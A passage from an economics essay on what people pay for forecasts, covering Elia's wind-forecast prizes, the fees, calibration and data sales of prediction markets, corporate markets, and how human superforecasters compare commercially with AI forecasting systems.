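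Still, the improvement would not have to save much to justify the prizes. If the average day-ahead error for offshore wind is 150 MW, a 7% reduction removes 10.5 MW of error in an average hour, or about 92,000 MWh over a year. The prize pool would then pay for itself if each MWh of error avoided saved more than about 90 cents. But some of those savings would not reach Elia. The companies that sell the wind power pay for much of the imbalance when output differs from their plans, and they use their own forecasts. Later forecasts also correct many day-ahead errors before they cost anything.

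Predico's prizes can be this low partly because a forecaster who already has a weather model can enter another contest at little extra cost. Some people also compete for the experience. *Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition* (Browell, 2024) describes a three-month contest in forecasting and trading wind and solar power with $21,000 in prizes, about as much as Predico pays for forecasts of one resource over the same period.

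Predico makes it easier for an unknown forecaster to find a buyer. Because Elia pays only after it has seen the results, a newcomer can start earning prizes without the years of evidence that a careful buyer might otherwise want. Newcomers still have to apply and supply at least 30 days of past forecasts, and under Predico's rulebook they are expected to do at least as well as Elia's current forecast. Elia may also ask for a trial forecast before admitting them. But Predico doesn't offer a large reward for being much better than everyone else. A forecaster with a big lead on Belgian wind could win at most €25,920 a year, and with enough capital would probably make more by trading on its forecasts. Vitali and Pinson expect a forecasting market to appeal mainly to people who lack the capital or market access to trade, or who don't want to risk losing money.

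## Prediction markets: probabilities as a by-product of trading

Elia pays forecasters for their probabilities, whereas a prediction market charges people a fee to bet against one another on whether something will happen. The price of the bet serves as a forecast that anyone can read. The two largest exchanges are Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates, and Polymarket, which built its original platform on a blockchain and opened a separate American one in May 2026.

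### From a price to a probability

The basic contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Ignoring fees, someone who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain by buying at any price below 70 cents or selling at any price above it. If a buyer pays 62 cents, the seller puts up 38 cents, and the winner takes the dollar. Traders who think 62 cents is too low keep buying until the price reaches their own estimate or they run out of money. That is why people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance.

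The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that the price need not equal the traders' average belief. Suppose 60 traders think the chance is 95%, 40 think it is 35%, and each stakes $100. The two sides balance at 60 cents, where the buyers' $6,000 and the sellers' $4,000 together back 10,000 contracts. But the average belief is 71%. (If everyone staked by the Kelly rule, the price would equal the average.)

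A set of contracts on the same quantity gives a whole distribution. Kalshi lists contracts on tomorrow's high temperature in several cities, each covering a different range. Here is an invented day:

| High temperature | Price | Chance of this range or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 81°F or lower | 10¢ | 100% |
| 82–83°F | 20¢ | 90% |
| 84–85°F | 30¢ | 70% |
| 86–87°F | 25¢ | 40% |
| 88–89°F | 10¢ | 15% |
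| 90°F or higher | 5¢ | 5% |

Multiplying the middle of each range by its price and adding the results gives an average forecast of about 84.9°F, if the two open-ended ranges count as 80.5°F and 90.5°F. The 75th percentile, which an electricity supplier might plan for, is between 86°F and 87°F. Real prices often add up to slightly more than $1, so a user first divides each price by the total.

### What traders pay

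Exchanges earn most when the outcome is uncertain. In 2025, Kalshi's standard fee for a trader who accepted someone else's offer was 0.07 × p × (1 − p) per contract, where p is the price in dollars. That comes to 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract and about 0.6 cents on a 10-cent one.

Kalshi's trading volume from July to September was about $142 billion, including about $68 billion in parlays, which pay only if several things all happen (Gouker 2026, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*). Industry figures usually count each contract at its full $1 payout, so someone who spends $5 on 100 longshots adds $100 to the total.

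Kalshi's revenue passed an annual rate of $4 billion in July, when the soccer World Cup drew many bettors. 董's Chinese report *估值半年翻倍！Kalshi完成10亿美元融资，最新估值400亿美元* relays this figure from the technology news site The Information. At that rate, revenue was about 0.7 cents per contract, based on average monthly volume in that quarter. The trading app Robinhood, whose customers also buy these contracts, earned $173 million from them on $16.4 billion of volume, or about one cent per contract.

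Polymarket's revenue reached an annual rate of more than $1.8 billion by November, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026). Trading on its American platform rose from about $4 billion in June to nearly $15 billion in October.

If Kalshi kept up its July rate for a year, it would earn about as much as Moody's earned from ratings in 2025. Investors appear to expect further growth. In October they valued the company at $40 billion, up from $22 billion in May.

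### Who loses to whom

Before fees, one trader's gain is another's loss, so traders as a group lose whatever the exchange and brokers collect. Apart from fees, money moves from less skilled traders to more skilled ones.

Eric Zitzewitz, a Dartmouth economist who studies prediction markets, divides the institutions that trade in them into three groups. The first quotes prices to buyers and sellers and tries to keep its own positions balanced. The second takes the opposite side of parlays, and the third looks for small traders' mistakes, such as paying too much for longshots. Chernikova (2026) reports in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* that he thinks all three are becoming more active. Kalshi told Chernikova that institutions other than market makers traded $26.3 billion in October, up from $623 million in April.

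Parlays show why institutions want to take the other side of bettors' trades. Suppose bettors pay 52 cents for a contract worth 50 on each of five independent, even games. A contract that pays only if all five bets win then costs about 3.8 cents and is worth 3.1. The overcharge is 4% on one game but almost 22% on the parlay, and few people betting on a phone will calculate it.

The New York City Council examined who loses money as part of an inquiry into how these companies advertise. Gouker (2026), in *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*, quotes its findings of "highly disproportionate net losses" among young people compared with older users, and among individual accounts compared with institutional ones. The Council has scheduled a hearing for December 14. The findings match what Zitzewitz's account would predict, though they are preliminary and the Council wants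 to regulate the industry's marketing.

Some traders knowingly lose money because they are buying insurance. Kalshi says some farmers buy contracts that pay out in a heat wave. Greenlight Commodities, a Houston broker, has arranged trades of $25,000 to $7 million and describes all of them as hedges. Its first customer was an environmental fund that wanted protection around California's auction of carbon permits. Greenlight had earlier pitched such trades to its longtime power and gas clients, expecting them to try a small one on gas storage figures, but none did. When Chernikova spoke to the firm, it had about five active trading parties.

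### What anyone pays for the probabilities

The largest known buyer of prediction-market data is Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange. In October 2025 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Polymarket and to distribute its data worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *NYSE Owner to Invest $2 Billion in Betting Firm Polymarket* (2025). ICE paid $1 billion at the time and another $600 million in March 2026.

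That money bought shares in an exchange, so we can't infer a price for the data from it. ICE says it does not expect the investments to have a material effect on its results (*Intercontinental Exchange Announces New $600 Million Investment in Polymarket*, 2026).

The data product began in February 2026. ICE (2026) describes a feed of Polymarket's probabilities in a standard format, matched to the companies and securities they might affect, with past prices for testing trading strategies. ICE, the exclusive provider to institutional investors, sells the feed as part of a service that also covers Reddit posts and Dow Jones news, which suggests that customers see it as another sign of what other people think.

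In December 2025, ICE's chief executive, Jeffrey Sprecher, estimated that about 5,000 of its 10,000 customers would be interested (Bloomberg, *NYSE Owner Sees Half of Clients Interested in Prediction Markets*, 2025). ICE has not said what customers pay. If all 5,000 paid $10,000 a year, the feed would bring in $50 million, or about 3% of Polymarket's revenue rate in November. Each would have to pay $360,000 a year to match that rate.

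ICE's own exchanges suggest a more generous ceiling. In ICE's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives reported exchange revenue of $1.8 billion for the quarter, of which $405 million came from data services and fees for listing companies on the stock exchange. That is a little over a fifth, on markets where investors have bought prices for decades. Here is how these possibilities compare with what the two exchanges earn:

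| Income | Annual rate |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, total revenue in July 2026 | over $4 billion |
| Polymarket, total revenue in November 2026 | over $1.8 billion |
| Polymarket's data, if it supplied a fifth of that revenue | about $360 million |
| Polymarket's data, if 5,000 ICE customers paid $10,000 each | $50 million |

The fifth is probably too high for now. *ICE Posts Record Earnings, Doubles Down on Polymarket Data* (Cross, 2026) reports that when an analyst on the call asked what was driving subscription growth at ICE's data division, an executive gave Polymarket as an example. But the division's total quarterly recurring revenue rose by only about $38 million over the year, its growth had been picking up for more than a year, and the Polymarket feed was seven weeks old when the quarter ended.

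Under a deal announced in August 2026, The Weather Company supplies Kalshi with the temperature and rainfall readings that decide which contracts pay, after comparing each with nearby stations and weather models. In return, it plans to show Kalshi's probabilities to some users of weather.com and its app. Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) mentions no payment in either direction. A French investigation into suspected tampering with a weather station at a Paris airport earlier in the year shows why Kalshi needs trustworthy readings.

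News organizations also show the odds. CNBC has disclosed a commercial relationship with Kalshi that includes customer acquisition and a minority investment. Companies normally pay for help in finding customers, so Kalshi probably pays CNBC as part of the deal. If a probability on a news site works as an advertisement for the bet, the exchange has good reason to give the number away and may even benefit from paying publishers to display it.

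### How accurate the temperature markets are

*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compares Kalshi's market forecasts with six public forecasts for seven American cities, on 7,590 city-days between January 2022 and August 2026. The market forecasts are the averages implied by Kalshi's temperature ladders, and the comparison uses only what each forecaster had published by the same hour. The best public forecast was the National Blend of Models, in which the National Weather Service combines many forecasts and corrects them statistically.

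This is how much smaller the market's typical error was, measured as root mean squared error:

| Compared with | 11 a.m. Eastern the day before | 7 p.m. local time the day before | Morning of the day itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Blend of Models | 9.8% | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| Official Weather Service forecast | 13.9% | 17.0% | 19.3% |
| ECMWF, corrected for bias | 26.4% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| Best mix of all six public forecasts | 3.1% | 4.3% | 3.0% |

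Crosier built the mix by weighting each public forecast and refitting the weights daily for each city, using only data from earlier days. Anyone with an archive of forecasts could do the same. The last figure in that row is significant only at the 10% level, so chance could more easily explain it.

Traders start with an advantage because they can read every public forecast before they bet, combine them, and add whatever the meteorologists missed. Most of the market's 10% lead over the best single product comes from combining forecasts, as the mix does. The market's remaining lead over the mix is less than a tenth of a degree. Patrick Brown studied another exchange, ForecastEx, at 24 locations in 2026 and also found that the market was much more accurate than any single forecast but only slightly more accurate than a corrected combination.

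The market's lead over the National Blend was biggest in Chicago, New York and Philadelphia, where forecasting is hard because it requires timing the arrival of winter cold fronts. In Miami, where the weather changes little from day to day, the market did no better.

Crosier suggests that electricity companies could save money by using the market's forecast. In the Chicago area, each degree above 75°F adds roughly 340 to 480 megawatts (MW) to the evening peak, so Crosier estimates that the market's lead in accuracy would cut scheduling error by more than 100 MW on a summer day, arguably worth tens of thousands of dollars. That estimate looks too high because it uses the average lead for the whole year. From July to October, the market beat the National Blend by only 1–4%. With a typical error of about 2°F, that is at most 0.08 degrees, or less than 40 MW. The utility could get part of that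 gain by combining the free forecasts itself.

Still, a household or small business that won't build its own mix gets a better forecast from Kalshi for free, and Kalshi earns little from producing it. In August, weather and climate trading was on pace for $1.1 billion a year, which would bring in about $8 million at 0.7 cents per contract.

### Where prices go wrong

A market can have a good average forecast and still state bad probabilities. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested calibration with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025, covering 429,000 contracts. For each subject and each length of time before the contract closed, Le estimated how prices related to outcomes:

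log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price

If a is 0 and b is 1, prices are calibrated. Prices are too close to 50% when b is above 1 and too extreme when it is below 1. Ignoring a, a user can correct a price by raising its odds to the power b. A 70-cent price means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Le's figure for b is 1.83 for political contracts two days to a week before closing, which gives corrected odds of 4.7, or a chance of about 83%.

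The same calculation, using Le's values of b for Kalshi, shows what a 70-cent price has meant for each subject:

| Subject | 6–12 hours before closing | 2–7 days before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 79% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 70% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 68% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 69% | 71% | 69% |

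Sports prices are close to calibrated in the last week before closing. Political prices are too close to 50 cents at nearly every horizon, on both Polymarket and Kalshi. Weather prices are too far from 50 cents shortly before closing. Across all horizons, Le found that weather contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 69% of the time, and political ones about 89%.

For example, a builder whose precautions pay off only when the chance of bad weather is above 72% would lose money on average by acting on a weather contract price of 75 cents without correcting it.

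The political result rests on less evidence than the number of trades suggests. The data included only 6,609 political contracts from Kalshi, and many depended on the same few elections, so one surprising election night could change hundreds of outcomes at once. Le also estimates, using cautious assumptions, that about half of the variation in b across all groups of trades is noise.

Le doesn't claim to know why political prices are too close to 50%. Manski's argument is one possible explanation, since traders with fixed budgets in the example above produced a price of 60 cents when their average belief was 71%. Another is that correcting the price of a long-running contract ties up money for months to earn a few cents. On Kalshi, the prices of large political trades were even closer to 50% than those of small ones, although larger trades might be expected to come from better-informed people.

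These data end before many institutions began trading. If Zitzewitz is right that some of them make money by selling overpriced longshots, their trades should push prices in the same direction as Le's correction. A user who applied the 2025 corrections to 2026 prices could then overcorrect.

### Markets inside companies

Companies have also tried using prediction markets to get forecasts from their employees. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) covers markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed producer of basic materials. Google's employees traded with play money for a chance to win prizes, betting on questions such as whether a product would launch on time. Ford's employees forecast weekly car sales, among other things.

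Cowgill and Zitzewitz expected problems in the corporate markets they studied because few people traded, the rewards were small and some traders had a stake in the outcome. Even so, the markets' mean squared error was up to 25% lower than that of the companies' own expert forecasts. A 25% reduction in mean squared error is a 13% reduction in root mean squared error, slightly more than Kalshi's lead over the National Blend. At Google, prices were too optimistic about outcomes that were good for the company, but the errors shrank as traders gained experience and weaker traders left.

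Few companies kept such markets going, and the usual explanations have little to do with accuracy. The economist Robin Hanson, a longtime advocate of the idea, blames office politics. A manager who has promised to launch in June does not want colleagues to see a price that implies a 20% chance of a June launch, and the manager's superiors can no longer say that nobody warned them. Confidentiality is another problem. Only a handful of employees are allowed to know about the most important questions, such as whether to buy a competitor, and that is too few people for a market to work well.

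Prediction markets inside companies also lack people who bet for fun. On Kalshi, those people lose money to people who bet on information, and their losses pay for the forecast. If only well-informed people traded, each would have to wonder why anyone else would take the other side. An employer must therefore cover the traders' winnings itself.

Hanson worked out how to do this at a limited cost. The sponsor sets up a program that always offers to trade, and it pays traders according to how far they move the probability in the right direction. Someone who raises it from 50% to 80% on a contract where the sponsor has set the scale at $1,000 receives:

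if the event happens: $1,000 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) = $470
if it doesn't: $1,000 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) = −$916

If 80% is right, the trader gains $193 on average, which is what the sponsor pays to learn that the chance is 80% instead of 50%. However many people trade, the sponsor can't lose more than $693 on a yes/no question that starts at 50%. The payment is a form of the logarithmic score, so traders do best by moving the price to the probability they believe.

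At those prices the forecasts are cheap, and employees' time probably costs more than the prizes. So when a company drops a market that has beaten its in-house experts, saving money is unlikely to be the reason. The managers who would have to act on the forecasts evidently didn't want them enough to keep the market running.

### Betting or forecasting

Supporters of these exchanges can argue that people are now paying for probabilities on a large scale. Kalshi says its non-sports contracts bring in more than $1 billion a year. Non-sports contracts rose from 15% of Robinhood's trading in the second quarter of 2026 to about 30% in the third. Franklin Templeton, a large asset manager, is perhaps the clearest example of a customer that wants only the forecast, since it uses prediction-market data to form its investment views but does not bet on events. AQR, another investment firm, is looking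 into whether its models could trade on these markets directly.

Revenue from subjects other than sports still comes from betting. Someone who puts $50 on a Senate race may want to know who will win, but could have seen the market's probability for free. Robinhood's second-quarter figure also included June, the first month of the World Cup, when sports betting was unusually heavy, and the third quarter led up to the midterm elections.

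Sports and combination bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to November 20, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. If customers came for information, the most popular contracts should be those on questions that matter to many people's decisions. *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing* (Gouker and Ramsey, 2026) compares prediction markets with online sports betting, where DraftKings and FanDuel lead the American market though they don't usually offer the best prices. It concludes that "Most people just wanna gamble." A bettor who doesn't mind a poor price has even less reason to pay for an accurate probability.

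The evidence therefore favors the view that customers pay for the betting and readers get the forecast free. The forecast may still be worth a great deal to a farmer or an investor who acts on it, just as hurricane warnings are valuable to households that pay nothing for them. So Kalshi's $4 billion is very weak evidence of what farmers and investors would pay for the forecast.

Skilled forecasters can still earn money by trading on these exchanges, as they can on the energy markets, but only if others will bet against them, and sports attract the most such people. Zitzewitz hopes that these crowds will eventually help markets on other subjects grow. He considers climate one of the most important potential uses, and researchers, some backed by the reinsurance industry, have already run experimental markets on cyclones and the timing of El Niño. For now, weather and climate contracts account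 for roughly 0.2% of trading on Kalshi.

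## Paid forecasts of political and business events, by people and by AI

Kalshi and Polymarket list questions that crowds want to bet on. A manufacturer that needs to know whether a government will restrict exports of a particular metal before June may not find that question on either exchange, but it can pay forecasters to answer it. These forecasters take almost any question whose answer can later be checked, so their business is the closest existing one to a general question-answering predictor.

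### The tournament that started the trade

In 2011 IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Five research teams recruited volunteers to give probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that it beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

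Part of the lead came from how the project combined its volunteers' forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50%. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then sees separate evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds gives 49 to 9, so the combined evidence justifies 84%, though the average forecast is 70%.

Each year the project also picked its most accurate 2% of volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them on teams together. They remained more accurate than the others in later years, which luck alone would not explain. According to Tetlock and Gardner, their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other volunteers' forecasts 100 days ahead.

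The popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with secret information by 30% has weaker support. The figure comes from comparing the project's best combined forecast with prices on an internal market where analysts traded, so some of the gap probably came from the method of combining forecasts.

### What clients buy from human forecasters

Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, sells a subscription called FutureFirst, which provides daily probabilities and commentary from the company's superforecasters on all the questions they follow. Clients can also subscribe to a single channel, such as Middle East or US politics, or commission forecasts on their own questions. Good Judgment's *Forecasting Services* also lists training for clients who want to forecast for themselves. A rival, Hypermind, lets a client's staff forecast alongside its panel and delivers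 the results through dashboards, data feeds and PDF reports, according to Hypermind's *Usage & Benefits*.

Good Judgment advertises a free trial of FutureFirst but doesn't advertise a price. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters for a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. At a hypothetical price of $5,000 a question, a client with 500 questions would pay $2.5 million for one round of forecasts, and would need another round when the news changed. Anthony Vassalo, who co-directs forecasting at the research organization RAND, said that human forecasters would need months for a first pass through all the questions RAND tracks (Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025)).

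Metaculus, a public benefit corporation, runs a website where anyone can forecast and read the combined forecasts for free. It sells private versions of the platform, tournaments on a client's questions, and the services of its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their forecasting records. Its main public contest, the Metaculus Cup, offers $5,000 in prizes for four months of forecasting this fall. That is less than Elia pays in a month for forecasts of one wind or solar resource.

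Neither company publishes its revenue, so the split between customers and grants is unknown, but grants have mattered to both. IARPA paid for the tournament on which Good Judgment built its reputation, and Metaculus received $5.5 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so an AI model can't have read the answers in training. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction platforms such as Polymarket. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in late 2025, compared with 0.101 for the best model in its sample. A few months later the gap was 0.017,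 and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability.

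The comparison has a weakness, because the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the Institute agrees that its estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for this fall.

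Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which AI systems ("bots") and ten Pro Forecasters answer the same questions and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. It compares the combined forecast of the ten best bots with that of the Pros:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The results come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each score into the probability the Pros would have given an outcome that the bots gave 50%.

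| Season | Bots' score | Pros' probability where bots gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 56% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 60% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the Pros were really ahead, though four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

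Bots have also risen in the rankings of the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the public. In summer 2025 the London start-up Mantic finished eighth out of 549. A year later it beat all 676 human entrants, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026). The headline calls those entrants superforecasters, but most Cup entrants are amateurs. The contest has only about 60 questions, so luck can decide the order at the top. On August 20 Mantic was still fifth on the leaderboard, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

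Matching human forecasters is easier than beating a market. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price for questions that come from prediction platforms. By August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none had beaten those prices by more than luck would explain across so many tests. Most of those with enough resolved questions scored worse than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating it, but a program that repeated the price would have done about as well as they did.

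Some start-ups nevertheless report trading profits, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Both results could be right, because a trader can pick the few markets where the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench scores every question. A client can see the price for free when its question already has an active market, so it has more reason to pay for forecasts on questions without one, like the manufacturer's. Tests that take their questions from public platforms provide less evidence about how well forecasters do on such questions.

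### Who sells AI forecasts

Mantic, which two researchers founded in 2024, hopes to sell to businesses and governments. It raised $4 million in August 2025 (UKTN's *AI startup that ‘predicts’ world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025)) and another $25 million in September 2026. Investors in the second round included Microsoft's venture fund, the trading firm DRW and Thinking Machines Lab, whose software Mantic uses to train its models. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, most successful systems had given a general model better information, whereas Mantic also trains models specifically to forecast.

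FutureSearch and Preseen sell similar services. Lightning Rod offers a small model that a customer can train on its own subject and run on its own computers, which would suit a company that wants to keep its questions private. In November a Chinese start-up, Prophetlab, raised tens of millions, probably of yuan (雷峰网's *独家丨预测引擎 Prophetlab 获数千万种子轮，常春藤资本等机构联合投资*).

These companies have not disclosed their revenue. Investors have put $29 million into Mantic based on what they hope the business will become. At its July revenue rate, Kalshi brings in more than that in three days.

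Sellers of specialized AI forecasts may struggle to charge high prices for long. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported a Metaculus estimate that specialized forecasting software was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. By November, its author, Scott Alexander, put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialized systems. A client that can wait six months can therefore get much the same accuracy from a subscription it may already have. Hobbyists can compete too; they built seven of the ten best bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament.

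### How long skill takes to prove

A company may ask only a few political questions a year, so it has few chances to check a forecaster's skill. Suppose the true probability on each question is 80%, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 65%. The first forecaster's Brier score will be lower by (0.80 − 0.65)², or 0.0225, on average, slightly more than superforecasters' lead over AI in early 2026. The first forecaster's lead reaches two standard errors after about 114 independent questions. A company that asks ten a year would need more than 11 years to detect it, while AI closed a gap of similar size in about six months.

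A seller's record on other people's questions may not carry over to the buyer's. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a 2026 analysis of about a million questions on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts about AI itself have been poor. Alexander notes that earlier this summer top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, during 2026. One such surprise proves little, but Alexander cites it as part of a long run of forecasts that underestimated AI.

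### What a customer will pay an unfamiliar forecaster

Even a skilled forecaster's predictions may be hard to interpret at first. Lukyanov and Ogorodnikov (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Forecasts*, model a company with no competitors that sells forecasts of a quantity such as next year's demand. Its method always leans towards a particular level, which neither the company nor its customers know at first. A customer who receives a high forecast therefore can't tell whether the evidence points to high demand or the method usually produces high numbers.

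Start with the easier case, in which customers know the tendency and can correct for it. Suppose there are 1,000 customers whose stakes are spread evenly. The forecast is worth $50,000 to the customer with the most at stake, almost nothing to the one with the least, and $25 million to all of them together. Customers buy if the forecast is worth at least its price, so:

revenue = price × 1,000 × (1 − price / $50,000)

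At a price of $10,000, 800 customers buy the forecast and the seller earns $8 million. At $40,000, 200 buy and the seller earns the same amount. The seller earns the most at $25,000, half of what the forecast is worth to the highest-stakes customer. Half of the customers then buy, and the seller earns $12.5 million, half of the total value. The buyers gain $6.25 million in value beyond what they pay. The remaining $6.25 million is lost because the other 500 customers don't get the forecast, even though sending it to them would cost nothing.

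The seller earns half of the forecast's value, however good the forecast is, but only because stakes are evenly spread and the seller has no competitors. Competition among several AI companies with similar accuracy would push the price down.

The table shows the case where customers don't know the tendency. It applies the numerical example in Lukyanov and Ogorodnikov's paper to the same 1,000 customers. The evidence behind the forecast is equally good in every row.

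| What customers know about the method | Value to highest-stakes customer | Best price | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | $8,300 | $4,200 | $2.1 million |
| One earlier forecast | $27,300 | $13,600 | $6.8 million |
| Its exact tendency | $50,000 | $25,000 | $12.5 million |

In the model, a well-understood seller earns six times as much as an unfamiliar one, even though nobody doubts the seller's competence. Customers use old forecasts to learn how to correct new ones. For example, a grower could learn that "15%" from a particular forecaster really means 40%. Real customers also have to find out whether a forecaster is competent, so a track record should matter even more to them.

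The model also predicts that a seller that cares enough about future sales will do less research for its first forecast, charging about $1,200 for it and $18,500 for the next, instead of $4,200 and $13,600. A forecast based on little evidence consists mostly of the method's own tendency, so customers learn more about the method from it than from a well-researched one. This depends on the assumption that more evidence reduces the weight of the tendency. Lukyanov and Ogorodnikov show that the effect disappears under a different formula, and they don't test it on real sellers.

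An independent check could reveal the tendency before the first sale. In the example, the check is worth $12.2 million to the seller and $18.7 million to the seller and its customers combined. If it cost $15 million, the seller would not buy it, because customers keep part of the gain. This is an argument for research funders to pay for public tests such as ForecastBench.

AI forecasters have an advantage here because they can answer thousands of test questions at little cost. Lukyanov and Ogorodnikov point out that a seller who can cheaply release enough sample forecasts has no reason to stay hard to interpret. But AI companies change their models often. Mantic's blog, for example, mentions both GPT-6 and Kimi K3, which come from different developers. If a new model is biased differently, customers have to learn its bias from scratch.

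### Reasons, advice and blame

A client may want more than an accurate probability. The manufacturer in the opening example has to decide whether to stockpile the metal, sign up another supplier or lobby the government. Knowing there is a 30% chance of export restrictions helps, but the company would also want to know why it is 30%, what news would change it and what its competitors are likely to do. Good Judgment and Hypermind sell explanations along with their probabilities. A consultant or lawyer can explain the situation and recommend what to do without giving a probability.

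Clients often want conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they take a particular action. The Forecasting Research Institute found in a test about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander this fall thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead people about cause and effect. If a retailer usually cuts its prices when demand is already falling, a forecaster could correctly predict weak sales in any year with a price cut, but that wouldn't mean the cut had reduced sales. Researchers at the Institute are studying this problem with the strategy game Freeciv, where, unlike with a real company, they can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the outcomes.

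A probability can also embarrass the person who asked for it. In 1951 a CIA estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce it, asked colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Such a phrase would have been hard to call wrong whatever happened. If an executive paid for a forecast that gave a project a 30% chance of success, went ahead and failed, the decision would be much harder to explain than if the forecast had been vague. The executive might still have been right, since a 30% chance can be worth taking when the reward is large, but a board that sees only the number and the failure may not agree. Managers can therefore prefer not to have the number on record, as with the prediction markets that companies ran for their own staff.

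Alexander notes that politicians are also hard to persuade. Investment firms have less reason to fear probability forecasts, because they can act on them without publishing them and measure the result in money. One of the endorsements on Good Judgment's website is from Man Group, a large investment manager, and DRW has invested in Mantic.

Cheap AI forecasts may reduce the embarrassment for everyone else. A manager who once needed a budget, a contract and several weeks to get a good probability can now ask an AI for one privately and never mention the answer. The seller then earns a software subscription fee instead of a consulting fee.

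## Which customers want a probability and which want a decision

A manager who gets a good probability from an AI still has to decide what to do, and customers differ in how much of that work they want to do themselves. Traders, reinsurers and grid operators buy a full probability distribution, or a few points on one, and use it to make their own decisions. Mortgage lenders and bond investors buy a rank or grade, which a rule turns into a decision. Many other firms, and most of the public, get an alert or a recommendation, such as a warning to prepare to de-ice planes.

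### Who can use the number

One explanation is that explicit probabilities sell where the buyer makes many similar decisions, knows its own costs and losses, has staff or software to use the number, and bears the result. Here is how well some of the customers fit:

| Customer | What it gets | Many similar decisions? | Knows its costs and losses? | Staff or software? | Bears the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
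| Electricity trader | Ensemble or percentiles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinsurer | Curve of possible losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elia | Q10, Q50 and Q90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Card issuer that keeps its loans | Credit score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mortgage lender that sells its loans | Credit score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Bond fund | Letter grade | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
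| Company with one political question | Probability and commentary | No | Roughly | Rarely | Yes |
| Household | Forecast or alert | Yes | Rarely | No | Yes |

The card issuer fits the pattern even though it buys a score that only ranks borrowers, because it converts that score into a probability itself. The mortgage lender is a better test, because it has the volume, staff and software to use a probability of default. But it passes on most of the risk, so it only needs to know which row of the fee table applies.

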